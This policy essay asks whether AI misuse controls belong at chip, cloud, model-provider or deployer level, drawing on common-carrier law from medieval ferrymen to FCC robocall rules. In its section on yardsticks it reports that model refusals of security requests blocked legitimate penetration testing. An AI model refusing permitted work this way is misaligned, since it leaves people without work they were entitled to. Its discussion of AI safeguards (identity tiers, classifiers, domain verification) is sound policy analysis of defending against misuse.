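# Should AI safety controls sit at infrastructure chokepoints or with deployers? What common-carrier law suggests

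## What are the layers of an AI service, and what is a common carrier?

Most people reach an AI model through a chain of companies. One firm designs the chips, another rents out data centres full of them, another runs the model, and another builds it into a product. Each can do something to stop people using AI for harm, and lawmakers have proposed rules for nearly all of them. Choosing between them resembles a problem that English courts, and later American ones, have worked on since the Middle Ages, which is when a business that serves the public must accept every customer and when it may turn someone away. Much of the answer lies in the law of common carriers. A common carrier is a business that offers carriage to the public at large and must serve everyone on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms. Railways are the standard example. The wider term intermediary covers any firm whose service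 stands between users and what they do with it, whether or not the firm is a common carrier.

### From chip to user

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the AI industry into seven stages. A request to an AI service does not pass through two of them, the suppliers of training data and the outside platforms (such as online shops and social networks) through which harm may later reach the world. The other five are the layers of the service.

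Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC manufactures about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. Such a layer is called a chokepoint because it has so few providers that a rule applied to them reaches most users. But chip makers never handle users' requests. The main controls at this layer are export rules, which determine who may buy the hardware.

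The next layer is compute providers, which rent out processors and data-centre capacity, usually as a cloud service. Three American businesses, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, supply most AI developers. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and get answers. The deployer builds the model into a product, and the user is the last layer. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out cloud capacity, develops models and offers its own chatbot. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore want lawmakers to regulate by role rather than by company.

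"Deployer" causes confusion because it has two meanings. The EU AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act, a firm that builds a model into a product it sells under its own name is a "provider", or more exactly a "downstream provider". So when a hospital buys an AI product, European lawyers call the hospital the deployer. Curl and Rozenshtein use the word for the firm that made the product, and that is its meaning here.

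For example, a programmer using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can pick one of Anthropic's Claude models and ask it to explain a bug. GitHub, the deployer, sends the request to a copy of Claude running at AWS, Google Cloud or Anthropic itself, and returns the answer through Copilot. According to GitHub, both the request and the answer pass through its own filters for harmful or offensive content. The other firms differ in what they keep. Amazon promises that Bedrock, its service for hosted models, does not store or log prompts. Anthropic has agreed to retain nothing from its generally available features in Copilot, but it makes an exception for Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model. It keeps that model's prompts and outputs to run classifiers, programs that flag text that looks like misuse.

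The programmer can also pick Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. GitHub and Microsoft host it themselves. The prompt never reaches Moonshot AI, the model's developer, so GitHub and Microsoft would have to run any checks at the model layer. GitHub warns customers that Kimi carries an elevated risk of producing harmful content.

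### The kinds of control

A misuse control is any measure meant to stop people from using AI to cause harm. Six kinds recur, but what they involve depends on the layer.

| Control | Compute provider | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Who rents the processors | Who holds the API account | Who the user is, and what rights the user has over the target |
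| Access tiers | Government licences for very large training runs (a proposal) | Stronger or less restricted models for verified customers | Riskier features for vetted accounts only |
| Filters | Mainly where the firm also hosts the model | Refusals trained into the model; classifiers on prompts and answers | Screening of what enters and leaves the product |
| Monitoring | Processor hours and energy use | Patterns in prompts and outputs, where the firm keeps them | What the user did in the product, and in what setting |
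| Account closure | Cuts off a whole company | Usually cuts off a deployer with all its users | Cuts off one user |
| Reporting | Foreign customers above a computing threshold (a proposal) | Serious safety incidents (California's SB 53) | Malfunctions and harm (a proposal) |

Much of what the compute column describes is not yet in effect. American presidents issued orders on KYC checks for cloud companies in 2021 and 2023, and Curl and Rozenshtein describe those requirements as "in flux". Companies already do what the model column describes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme that ties the use of its models for risky security work to identity and trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company added tiers two months later and gave users who passed the most demanding checks access to GPT-5.4-Cyber,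 a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers.

A control at one layer may also depend on another layer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires by default that people be able to review what its classifiers flag. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such review, so most customers who use Claude through Bedrock cannot join the program.

### One request, two possible senders

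A company might build a security-testing product on a model provider's API, with the model running in a rented cloud. A user might then enter the address of a hospital's server and ask the product to find flaws in it. That user could be the hospital's own security tester or a thief who wants the patient records, and both could word the request identically.

Products like this are already on sale. Tenzai, founded in 2025, sells what it calls an AI hacker, which attacks a customer's applications and delivers working exploits and the evidence needed to fix the vulnerabilities. It runs on AWS by default and uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Bedrock and direct APIs. Customers may test only targets they own or have written permission to test.

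That term is a promise by the customer, and a thief would make it too. OpenAI acknowledges that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to a patch or to a break-in. A deployer can, however, demand evidence. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* explains that before AWS Security Agent, the company's own testing product, attacks a public website, the customer must prove control of the domain. The customer can either add a code to the domain's entry in the domain name system (the internet's public directory) or place a file with a secret token on the web server. Most thieves could do neither, but the same is true of some honest contractors whom the hospital has hired but never given access to its web settings. AWS offers these contractors a manual route, in which they open a support case and explain why they have authority to run the test.

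### Ferrymen, innkeepers and the duty to serve

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber, an estuary in the north of England, overloaded his boat, and a customer's mare died. The King's Bench held the ferryman liable, even though the customer had no claim under the royal courts' rules at the time because he had no sealed contract and nobody had used force. Ray's *Off the Rails* treats the case as the start of a line of law under which anyone who took on a task and did it badly could owe damages.

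Usually the claimant still had to prove a specific promise. Courts dropped that requirement for the "public callings", trades whose members worked for anyone who came, such as innkeepers, carriers, farriers and tailors. Because these people had held themselves out to the public, courts treated them as having made a general promise to do the work with care. For some callings, the promise also included a duty to serve. William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* became the standard account of English law, wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign promises to take in all travellers, and that a traveller turned away "without good reason" can sue. In 1694, an English court had already held a carrier liable for refusing goods. Scholars dispute whether tailors and smiths ever owed this duty to serve. Ray finds that the duty survived at common law only for innkeepers and common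 carriers.

They also dispute the reason for it. Ray points to the traveller's vulnerability. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had refused a man who arrived after midnight, and the judge said that travellers need an inn most when they are out late on bad roads among robbers. *The Innkeeper's Tale* (1996) explains the duty mainly by crime inside inns, and rejects both monopoly and the innkeeper's implied promise as its source. The reason affects how widely the duty applies. An American court held in *Bonner v. Welborn* that a health resort was not an inn, because its guests came for a season and could agree terms in advance, which a stranger arriving at night cannot do.

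Ray describes a separate track for businesses that accepted a privilege from the state, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take land for their lines, and in return owed service to everyone. Railways fell under both tracks, and telegraph and telephone companies under this one. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, by contrast, denies that common carriage is a coherent field. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, looks at the wider group of regulated networks and utilities, which he finds linked by family resemblance rather than a checklist, and asks which layers of AI might belong to it. Because the category is disputed, it is safer to look at the particular duties than to argue from the label.

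The duty to serve has always had limits. Under the rule in *Johnson v. Midland Railway*, a nineteenth-century English case, a carrier had to accept goods only if they were of a kind it publicly offered to carry, the customer was willing to pay the usual price, and it had room. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes the modern American rail carrier's obligation as broad but not absolute, with courts and a federal board deciding its limits case by case. The ban on discrimination is also limited to unreasonable differences in how a carrier treats customers in the same position, so a railway may charge more for a longer haul but may not favour one of two shippers who want the same haul on the same terms.

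A carrier owed a strict duty of care for the goods in its possession, well beyond the ordinary negligence standard, but it was not generally responsible for what customers did with its service. A telephone company, for example, does not become a party to a fraud just because the fraudster made a call. Lawyers call this conduit liability, and Candeub (2023) discusses it as part of a regulatory deal in which a carrier accepts duties towards the public in exchange for legal advantages.

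### Must carry, may refuse, must block

Arguments about common carriage and AI often confuse three questions: must an intermediary carry, may it refuse, and must it block? Suppose the cloud company in the hospital case closes the account of the firm that makes the testing product. If the firm sues to restore its service, the court must decide whether the cloud company has to carry. If the cloud company defends the closure by citing signs of crime, the dispute is over whether it may refuse. If a statute requires the closure, the company must block, whatever its own judgement.

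Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Most shops may refuse a customer for almost any reason that discrimination law does not forbid, and they have no general duty to investigate the people they serve. A carrier with a duty to serve may still have grounds to decline. The judge in *Rex v. Ivens* required the inn to admit a traveller only "if the traveller conducts himself properly", and EBSCO's *Common carriers* recounts that in *Parrot v. Wells Fargo* (1872) the US Supreme Court accepted dangerous cargo as a valid exception to the duty. That exception allows a carrier to refuse, but another rule would be needed to require it to. A legislature can also order a carrier to cut off one customer without changing its duty to everyone else. So proving that a cloud company is not a common carrier shows that it may turn the thief away, but whether it must do so depends on other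 law.

### Four yardsticks

Overblocking means stopping lawful use along with the unlawful use that a control targets. A model that refuses every request to probe a server will refuse a hospital testing its own server as well as a thief. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have held up good-faith work, and Axios reports that the company designed GPT-5.4-Cyber to reduce this problem after security partners ran into refusals. Curl and Rozenshtein expect controls to be less precise the further they are from the user. A limit on chips, for example, holds back medical research as much as weapons development.

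Liability determines who pays when harm occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein start from the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. They would hold deployers responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that no deployer could reasonably have anticipated. They admit that this principle can be hard to apply, because most harms could have been prevented by more than one party, and people will disagree about whose cost was lowest.

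Legitimacy concerns what authority someone has to refuse a request and what the hospital's tester can do about a mistake. It matters for private companies as well as governments, since a firm that closes an account also judges its customer. Curl and Rozenshtein fear that government officials with broad authority to cut off computing could use that authority against companies the governing party dislikes.

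Someone refused by one AI product can try another, find a provider in a country with looser rules, or run an open-weight model on private hardware. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Curl and Rozenshtein expect circumvention to grow at the compute layer, because the better cloud controls work in the short term, the more reason developers and foreign governments have to build or rent capacity elsewhere.

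## When has the law made telephone companies refuse or block a customer?

A telephone company's duty to serve covers only lawful customers, but the company does not normally know what its customers say on the line. Between 1961 and 1992, Congress ordered American telephone companies to cut off or block gambling services, recorded sex lines, and paid information lines that broke consumer rules. Each time, Congress had to decide who would identify the offender and how a customer could object to a mistake.

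### A letter from the police

Congress dealt with gambling first, in a 1961 law (18 U.S.C. § 1084(d)). If a federal, state or local law-enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that a line is being used, or will be used, to illegally send or receive gambling information across state or national borders, the carrier must disconnect the line or refuse to supply it, after giving the subscriber reasonable notice. The carrier is not liable for damages or penalties for complying with the agency's notice. The subscriber can still ask a court, or a state or local tribunal or agency, to keep the line connected or restore it.

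Under this procedure, the carrier does not have to monitor calls or decide whether the subscriber broke the law, and the police do not need a judge to approve the notice beforehand. The subsection names no penalty for a carrier that ignores a notice, but it protects a carrier that complies from liability even if the police are wrong, so any resistance has to come from the subscriber.

*Tollin v. Diamond State Telephone Co.*, decided by the federal district court in Delaware in 1968, concerned a subscriber that did resist disconnection. Delaware Sports Service supplied quick horse-racing results, mainly to bookmakers. In October 1959 the state's attorney general wrote to the telephone company under a Delaware law that already required utilities to cut off gambling lines on written notice. A state court struck down that law a year later. The company then told Delaware Sports Service that it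 would disconnect the line under a different Delaware statute unless the subscriber complained to the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. It did, and the company agreed to wait.

The commission found in 1962 that the line was helping illegal gambling in several states. The subscriber appealed and lost, then sued in federal court for an injunction and lost again. That litigation ended in October 1966. The attorney general wrote again in November, and the company gave the subscriber nine days' notice. It disconnected the line on 30 November, seven years after the first letter.

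The people behind the service then sued for damages. They pointed out that the final letter did not mention section 1084(d), gambling information, interstate commerce or a violation of law. Judge Layton conceded that the attorney general could have drafted the letter more carefully. But he treated section 1084(d) as a regulatory rule rather than a criminal one, so he read it liberally and did not require particular wording. The letter referred to the earlier notices and the long litigation, and everyone involved knew what it meant. He held that the company was immune and dismissed the claim.

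Layton also said that the subscriber should have sought an injunction as soon as the company's last notice arrived. In that kind of case, the company has to prove that the subscriber probably used the line illegally, although Layton expected the law-enforcement agency to take over that job in practice. This burden of proof is an important safeguard because the attorney general's first letter claimed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the service was engaged in gambling. Without a hearing at which someone had to prove the gambling, that belief would have been enough to end the service for good.

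Delaware Sports Service stayed connected for seven years because first the telephone company and then the attorney general were willing to delay disconnection. Congress gave subscribers a right to sue, but it did not require carriers to keep a line open during the suit.

### From a total ban to a default block

Recorded sex lines, known at the time as "dial-a-porn", appeared in 1983. A message company rented a special line that let many callers hear the same recording at once. The telephone company added a charge to each caller's bill and passed part of it to the message company. In New York City alone, one service received six to seven million calls a month in the six months ending in April 1985.

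Some of the callers were children. Congress could prohibit obscene messages outright because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but adults have a First Amendment right to hear messages that are merely indecent, a milder category. The problem was how to keep children away from indecent messages without cutting off adults, when there was no way to tell a caller's age over the telephone network.

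The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, decided that existing law did not cover the recordings. So in 1983 Congress made it a crime to supply obscene or indecent commercial messages to anyone under 18, and told the FCC to write rules for how message companies could screen out children. A company that followed the rules would have a defence against prosecution.

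The FCC needed three attempts to write its rules. The first version gave a defence to companies that operated only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., or that took payment by credit card before playing the message. In *Carlin Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set aside the time limit because it kept adults from calling during the day and did not stop children from calling at night. The FCC replaced the limit with access codes, which message companies would post to adults after checking their age through a written application. In 1986 the court set those rules aside too, because the FCC had not properly considered equipment that would block calls at the customer's home. *A Post-Sable Look at Indecent Speech on the Airwaves* (Sheehan, 1993) adds the practical reason that New York's system could transmit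 only one way, while codes required two-way transmission.

The third version added scrambled messages, which callers could understand only with a descrambler sold to adults. The Second Circuit accepted it in January 1988 but told the FCC to reconsider if a less restrictive technology became available. The court also held that the statute could not apply to non-obscene speech.

All three versions made the message company, not the telephone company, responsible for screening. The message company produced the recordings and could ask callers for a credit card or an access code. In April 1988, without waiting to see how well this arrangement worked, Congress banned indecent as well as obscene commercial telephone messages, for adults and children alike.

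Sable Communications, an affiliate of Carlin, challenged the ban, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Sable v. FCC* in 1989. The justices upheld the ban on obscene messages by six votes to three and unanimously struck down the ban on indecent ones. The total ban had never taken effect, because a trial judge had confined the law to obscene messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Strikes Down Federal Dial-a-Porn Ban*.

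Justice White's opinion for the Court applied the test for restricting protected speech, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. White agreed that protecting children was a compelling interest but found no evidence that a total ban was the least restrictive means. When the government argued that children would get around the FCC's rules, he replied that nobody had yet tested those rules over time and that, for all the record showed, only a few of the most determined children would succeed. He also rejected a comparison with radio, because indecent language can take a radio listener by surprise, while the caller to a sex line has to dial a number and pay.

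Justice Scalia joined the opinion but thought that it rested on a value judgement. He wrote that the Court could have concluded from the same facts that the FCC's rules were inadequate because some children would get through, and that a total ban was therefore narrow enough. He agreed that too few children would get through to justify the ban, but how few is few enough depends partly on how bad the material is. The same problem arises with any control that lets some misuse through. A court or regulator has to decide how much misuse to accept before it turns to a blunter control, and engineering evidence can inform that decision but isn't enough to settle it.

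Congress tried again later in 1989, and this time it gave telephone companies a role. Under section 223(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier must, where technically feasible, block these messages from every telephone line unless the subscriber has asked for access in writing. The duty applies only if the carrier collects the charge for the message and passes some of it to the message company. Message companies that bill their own customers avoid the block but must still screen out children in one of the ways the FCC accepts.

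Carriers still did not have to listen to recordings. Under the FCC's 1990 rules, as Sheehan describes them, a message company that wanted a defence to prosecution had to notify the carrier that it offered sexually explicit messages. Congress protected a carrier that let calls through in good faith because the message company had not notified it, or because it lacked time to act on the notice. Congress also protected a carrier that can show it blocked calls in good faith. A message company can challenge a block in court, but only by arguing that its messages do not belong in the blocked category.

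Message companies argued that this default block was still too restrictive. They preferred voluntary blocking, already available in New York, under which the telephone company blocked the messages only if the subscriber asked. A federal trial judge in New York agreed and suspended the law. Only 4% of 4.6 million households had requested blocking, and the judge found no substantial evidence that parents had complained about their children reaching the lines. The judge also thought that parents should be mainly responsible for what their children heard.

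In *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991), the Second Circuit reversed this decision and drew the opposite conclusion from the low take-up, that voluntary blocking left most children unprotected. It cited a survey in which only half of New York households knew about the sex lines or the blocking. Parents would probably ask for blocking only after seeing a call on their bill, so the court also gave weight to a forensic psychologist's testimony that a single call could harm a child. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had upheld the law four months earlier, noting that voluntary blocking also left children able to reach services in other states.

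Sheehan argues that both courts misapplied *Sable*, because they upheld the default block even though a less restrictive method existed. The appeals judges answered that the less restrictive method was ineffective. That seems fair as far as it goes, but it is hard to reconcile with White's willingness to let a few determined children through. The stronger argument for the law is that adults could still get the service by writing a letter, whereas under the 1988 ban they could not get it at all.

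Even so, requiring a letter can put off many lawful customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) reported experts' view that the ruling could be fatal to an industry that depended on impulse calls. The trial judge had noted that default blocking in Pennsylvania had driven some companies out of business or made them change their messages. This may be because few households change the default. Only 4% in New York asked to block an open line, and perhaps not many more would ask to open a blocked one, so whoever sets the default may largely decide who uses the service.

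### When a prosecutor leans on the carrier

Scalia also pointed out in *Sable* that the Court had held that Congress could not ban indecent messages in this way, but had not held that telephone companies must carry them. In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. the Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1987), the Ninth Circuit had already considered a company that refused to carry such messages, first under a prosecutor's threat and then as its own policy.

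The company, known as Mountain Bell, began carrying Carlin's messages in early 1985 on its "976" network, a set of numbers for recorded services such as weather reports. Schools complained that children were calling. On 23 May a deputy county attorney in Arizona threatened to prosecute Mountain Bell under a state law against giving sexually explicit material to minors. The company gave Carlin five days' notice that it would cut off the service and asked a federal court to determine its duties. At a preliminary hearing, the judge found that Carlin was breaking the Arizona law and ordered the company to cut off the service, which it did on 29 May. Its officers then decided to refuse all "adult entertainment" on the 976 network, even where the messages were legal, and announced the policy on 3 June. Carlin sued, and a second judge ordered the company to restore the service.

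The appeals judges unanimously held that the first cut-off was unconstitutional. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so Carlin first had to show that the state was responsible. The court found that the threat of prosecution was enough to establish this. Mountain Bell suggested that it might have acted for its own reasons, but the court considered this irrelevant. It relied on *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), in which a city had ordered restaurants to segregate their customers by race. The Supreme Court held the city responsible for one restaurant's segregation even if the manager would have done the same without the order.

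The court attributed the cut-off to the state and gave two reasons why the state could not do it. First, the prosecutor had made his threat before any court had found a message obscene, and the threat closed Carlin's whole service. Second, the Arizona law was too broad to apply to a telephone service that adults were entitled to use. Instead of threatening the carrier, the state could prosecute Carlin for obscenity or set up a permit system with proper safeguards.

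Two of the three judges nevertheless held that Mountain Bell's later policy was lawful. Arizona's ban on discrimination by utilities allowed reasonable business distinctions, as such bans usually do. An Arizona court had already let the same company refuse yellow pages advertisements that included prices. The new policy applied to every adult-message company, protected Mountain Bell from possible obscenity charges and was consistent with the state's aim of protecting children. Judge Sneed, who wrote the opinion, also doubted whether common-carrier law suited the 976 network. Thousands of people could hear the same recording at once, so he thought the company was more like a small radio station than a carrier of private conversations.

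The constitutional claim against the policy also failed, because the majority no longer found state action. Carlin argued that Mountain Bell was still giving in to the prosecutor. Sneed replied that the company's motives did not matter, since the court's ruling now protected it from state pressure. Mountain Bell was free to decide whether to resume service to Carlin.

This is the weak point of the decision. Judge William Canby, who dissented on the policy, objected that this reasoning would prevent anyone from ever winning an injunction against a company that acted under state pressure, because winning the case would always remove the pressure. He also saw no evidence that the state had withdrawn its threat, and noted that Mountain Bell had adopted the policy only about ten days after receiving the threat. In his view, the injunction should have stayed in place until the threats had receded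 and the company could show that its refusal was independent.

The one good argument for the majority's decision is that Carlin had given up its claim for damages, so the court had to decide only what would happen in future, and a permanent injunction would have made a private company carry messages it did not want. Canby's proposal largely meets that concern, since the trial court could have lifted the injunction later. The majority instead judged a June 1985 policy by the freedom that Mountain Bell gained from a September 1987 ruling. Under this approach, an official who is not allowed to order a cut-off could still obtain one if the company turns the demand into its own general policy.

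In the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firms Can Ban ‘Dial-a-Porn’ Lines, Court Says*, Mountain Bell's chief lawyer said that the company could now act as a private party and choose its contracts. Pacific Bell had dropped its own legal effort against dial-a-porn lines after California's regulator decided to stay neutral on content, but it told the newspaper that it would look at the issue again.

In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. South Cent. Bell Telephone Co* (1984), the Louisiana Court of Appeal treated a phone company's disconnection of a customer as an act of the state, even though no prosecutor had threatened the company, because protecting minors from obscenity is ordinarily the state's job. The court still upheld the company's terms of service, which allowed it to disconnect, without advance notice, any line whose messages it considered obscene or sexually explicit. Carlin had played a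 recording similar to one that a judge had just found obscene. The company disconnected the line on a Friday with an hour's warning, and Carlin had a court hearing on the Monday. The appeal court thought such quick review was enough protection.

The state's role was clearer in California, where the utilities commission had adopted a rule authorising telephone companies to disconnect sexually explicit services under certain conditions. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge James Browning, upheld a judgment for the message companies that had challenged the rule, but held that they could not sue the commission itself. Together, the cases leave a carrier considerable freedom to refuse a category of business, but that freedom is much less secure if a public official has asked for the refusal or written the rule behind it.

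### What the carrier should have known

In 1992 Congress regulated pay-per-call services, which charge callers for information or entertainment on top of the call. Under section 228, titled *Regulation of carrier offering of pay-per-call services* in the U.S. Code, the FCC must require a carrier to terminate a service if the carrier "knows or reasonably should know" that the service is breaking federal consumer rules on these calls. The duty applies to carriers that assign the special numbers these services use, and it does not depend on a police notice or on the service labeling itself.

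Congress gave these carriers some of the information they would need. A carrier's contract with each service must require the service to follow the consumer rules. The carrier must also keep a list of the services it carries, with each one's offering, price and business address, available to government agencies and other interested people. When someone complains about a charge for a toll-free number, the carrier must investigate promptly. It may terminate the service if it reasonably finds the complaint valid and the service cannot produce the written agreement that the law requires.

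The phrase "reasonably should know" means that a carrier cannot protect itself by ignoring evidence. If hundreds of callers complained that a service had hidden its prices, the carrier could hardly claim it had no reason for suspicion. But the termination rule does not specify how thoroughly a carrier must check when nobody complains. Regulators have since gone further with robocalls and expect carriers to vet customers in advance.

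Section 228 gives carriers more protection when they terminate a service than when they keep it. A carrier is not liable merely for carrying or billing a call, unless it knew or should have known that the service was illegal. If it terminates a service to comply with the law, the service can win a lawsuit only if it shows that the carrier acted in bad faith. A cautious carrier will therefore drop a customer whose service may be illegal, because keeping one is legally riskier.

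The control for individual callers was lighter than the one for sex lines. Local telephone companies had to let subscribers block paid numbers, free for an initial period, but those numbers stayed available unless the subscriber chose to block them. Congress has also barred carriers from cutting off a subscriber's local or long-distance service over unpaid pay-per-call charges.

The difference between the gambling and pay-per-call rules would matter a good deal to a cloud company. In the example of the security-testing product and the hospital's server, a rule like section 1084(d) would let the cloud company wait for a police letter about the account of the firm that makes the product. A rule like section 228 would require the company to judge for itself, from whatever it could see, whether that firm was breaking the law.

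### The rules side by side

The table sets the three statutory duties beside Mountain Bell's voluntary policy.

| | Trigger | Who decides | What the carrier does | Carrier's protection | Customer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, section 1084(d) | Written notice of illegal use | Law-enforcement agency | Must disconnect or refuse, after reasonable notice | Complete, for acts in compliance with the notice | Court, tribunal or agency; in an injunction case, the carrier must prove illegal use |
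| Sex lines, section 223(c) | Messages in the restricted category, if the carrier collects and passes on the charge | Message company declares itself; subscriber chooses access | Must block until the subscriber asks in writing | Covers blocking and some failures to block, if in good faith | Court, but only on whether the messages belong in the category |
| Paid lines, section 228 | Carrier knows or should know of a violation | Carrier | Must terminate the service | Covers termination in good faith, and carriage without actual or expected knowledge | FCC rules set the termination procedure; a suit requires proof of bad faith |
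| Mountain Bell's adult-message policy | Company's business judgement | Carrier | May refuse | No special immunity; the policy survived challenge | Ordinary lawsuit, which Carlin lost |

All three statutes protect a carrier that blocks in compliance with them, and none requires it to monitor conversations. They apply to whole lines or numbers, so a service that carried both lawful and unlawful messages could lose both. The sex-line statute focuses on carriers that bill for the service, and the pay-per-call statute on carriers that assign it special numbers, so both target carriers with a closer commercial tie to the service.

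Customers' ability to challenge a refusal or block varies much more, and it is weakest where the carrier makes the decision. A gambling subscriber could demand a hearing at which someone else had to prove the illegal use. A sex-line company could dispute only its classification. A pay-per-call company that sued its carrier had to prove bad faith, so it had no claim if the carrier made an honest mistake.

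## Why do regulators now make telephone companies vet their customers?

A robocall is a call that a computer dials, usually to play a recorded message. Pharmacies and schools routinely make lawful ones. Fraudsters make illegal ones, often pretending to be a bank or a government office, and the FCC now expects telephone companies to keep those callers off the network. In 2007 it took nearly the opposite position, ruling that carriers could not block traffic after some long-distance companies refused to connect calls to chat and conference lines that cost them high fees. It treated blocking as an unjust practice under section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which governs the conduct of common carriers. The FCC now cites the same section as its authority to make companies screen their customers.

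Cheap internet calling lets a fraudster with a computer place huge numbers of calls, display a false number (known as spoofing) and move to another company when one closes the account. The procedure Congress chose for gambling lines in 1961, in which police send a letter about a particular line, is too slow to stop this. So the FCC loosened its ban on blocking calls in stages. In 2015 it confirmed that companies could block calls for subscribers who asked. In 2017 it let them block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned numbers, without asking the subscriber. In 2019 it let them block suspicious calls by default if subscribers could opt out. Congress passed the TRACED Act the same year, ordering the FCC to make companies authenticate caller ID, and the FCC then began to require measures it had previously only permitted.

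### One call, several companies

A call often passes through several companies. The originating provider serves the caller, intermediate providers pass the call along, and the terminating provider delivers it to the person who answers.

A rule the FCC adopted in 2020 requires originating providers to know their customers and to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), providers may choose their own measures as long as these actually restrict illegal calling.

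The originating provider also vouches for the caller's number, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. It attaches a digital signature to the call with one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number displayed. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to use the number. A C means it knows only where it received the call from. The terminating provider can check the signature. The system works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment can lose its signature.

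The reliability of an A rating depends on the company that gives it. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had failed to make reasonable checks on its customers and had wrongly signed spoofed robocalls with an A. The calls went to New Hampshire voters before that year's presidential primary and used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. In a settlement, Lingo agreed to collect records proving each customer's legal name, address and good standing, and to confirm that the customer was in the business it claimed. The following year the FCC asked for comment on how far to trust A ratings, as TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025) notes.

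The next safeguard is the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list that opened in 2021. Every voice provider must file its business details and a plan for preventing illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) puts the number of filings at over 11,000. A company may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider is on the list, so when a provider is removed, the others must stop taking its calls.

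Belthrough, a small provider, went through the full procedure. The FCC notified it of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025 and issued an initial finding against it in February 2026. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes the final finding and removal order, which followed by mid-March. Belthrough had not responded meaningfully or reported any investigation, and it was still transmitting suspected illegal calls that impersonated internet companies and banks. The process took about six months, far less than the seven years that Delaware Sports Service kept its gambling line, but a robocaller can make many calls in that time.

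Even without an FCC order, companies further along the call path must also take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the providers sending them calls are not using them to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

Phone companies must also block calls that display a number on a reasonable "do-not-originate" list. PRIA's *Phone Companies Must Now Block Those Pesky Illegal Robocalls* describes this requirement as applying to all domestic voice providers. The list is for numbers that should never make calls, such as a tax office's line that only receives them. Blocking these calls takes little judgement, since any call that displays such a number is almost certainly spoofed.

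Other blocking remains voluntary and needs much more judgement. A terminating provider may use software to identify, from calling patterns, calls its subscribers probably do not want, and block them. Section 64.1200 of the FCC's rules gives the provider a safe harbour if it lets subscribers opt out, applies its tests to all callers without discrimination, and gives callers a free way to contest mistakes. The old ban on unreasonable discrimination therefore still limits how a company may block calls.

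### The FCC's checklist

On 30 April 2026 the FCC began to replace the open-ended duty to know customers with something closer to a checklist. It asked for comment on requiring originating providers to collect and verify the following before a customer could make calls.

| | Every new or renewing customer | High-volume customers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Name, physical address, government ID number and a second telephone number | Purpose of the calls, and the internet address they will come from |
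| Proof | Supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID | Company formation records, proof of good standing, outside records of the address, and signs of a real business such as a shop or website |

The customer checks are modeled on banking rules, which require banks to identify customers to prevent money laundering and to keep the records for five years after an account closes. Telephone companies would keep their records for four years after a customer leaves, to match the time limit for bringing cases over spoofing and intentional illegal robocalls. They might also have to check a customer again if, for example, a dormant account suddenly made a large number of calls. The FCC lists payment in cryptocurrency and the use of a virtual office as warning signs.

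The FCC posed most of this as questions and drafted rule text only for the penalty, a base fine of $2,500 per call for breaking the know-your-customer rule. A company that failed to vet a customer who then made 10,000 illegal calls would face a base fine of $25 million. The FCC considered fining companies per customer instead, but then the base fine would be the same whether the customer made ten illegal calls or ten million.

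On 20 May the FCC proposed similarly detailed rules for companies that receive calls from other providers. These companies would have to collect and verify information from each provider, look into its compliance with FCC rules and monitor its traffic. They would also have to refuse or end service to any provider that is, or is likely to be, the source of illegal calls. *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026) calls the plan for closer FCC oversight of caller-ID authentication a significant shift.

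The refusal duty is the most drastic part because cutting off a whole company also cuts off its lawful customers. "Likely to be" is a low threshold for doing that, and it is easier to meet than the "knows or reasonably should know" test for paid information lines, which requires an actual violation.

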